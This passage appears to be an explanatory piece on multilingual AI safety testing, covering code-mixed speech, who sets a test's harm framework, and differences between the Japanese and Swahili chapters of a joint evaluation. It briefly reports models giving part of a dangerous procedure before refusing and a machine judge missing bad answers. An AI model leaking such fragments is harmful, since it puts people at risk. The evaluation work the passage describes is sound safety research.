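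Researchers are needed to decide what to measure. For example, hundreds of millions of people ordinarily mix languages when they speak, which is called code-mixing, but a company that tests one language at a time would miss safety failures in mixed speech. Two of the three researchers who summarised the evidence work at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, where they would hear mixed speech every day and so have more reason to study it than someone in California.

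Adan and colleagues distinguish contributing content to a test, such as translations or new questions, from setting its framework, which includes what counts as harm and how to score it. The joint test's chapters on Japanese and Swahili show why the distinction matters. Japan's team ran the models itself, devised its own scale of harm and worked out how many bad answers the machine judge had missed. Kenya's team found many of the same faults, including answers that gave part of a dangerous procedure before refusing, but its chapter contains no failure rates. Without those rates, a developer could not use the chapter to check whether its next model had improved in Swahili, though it could do so for Japanese.
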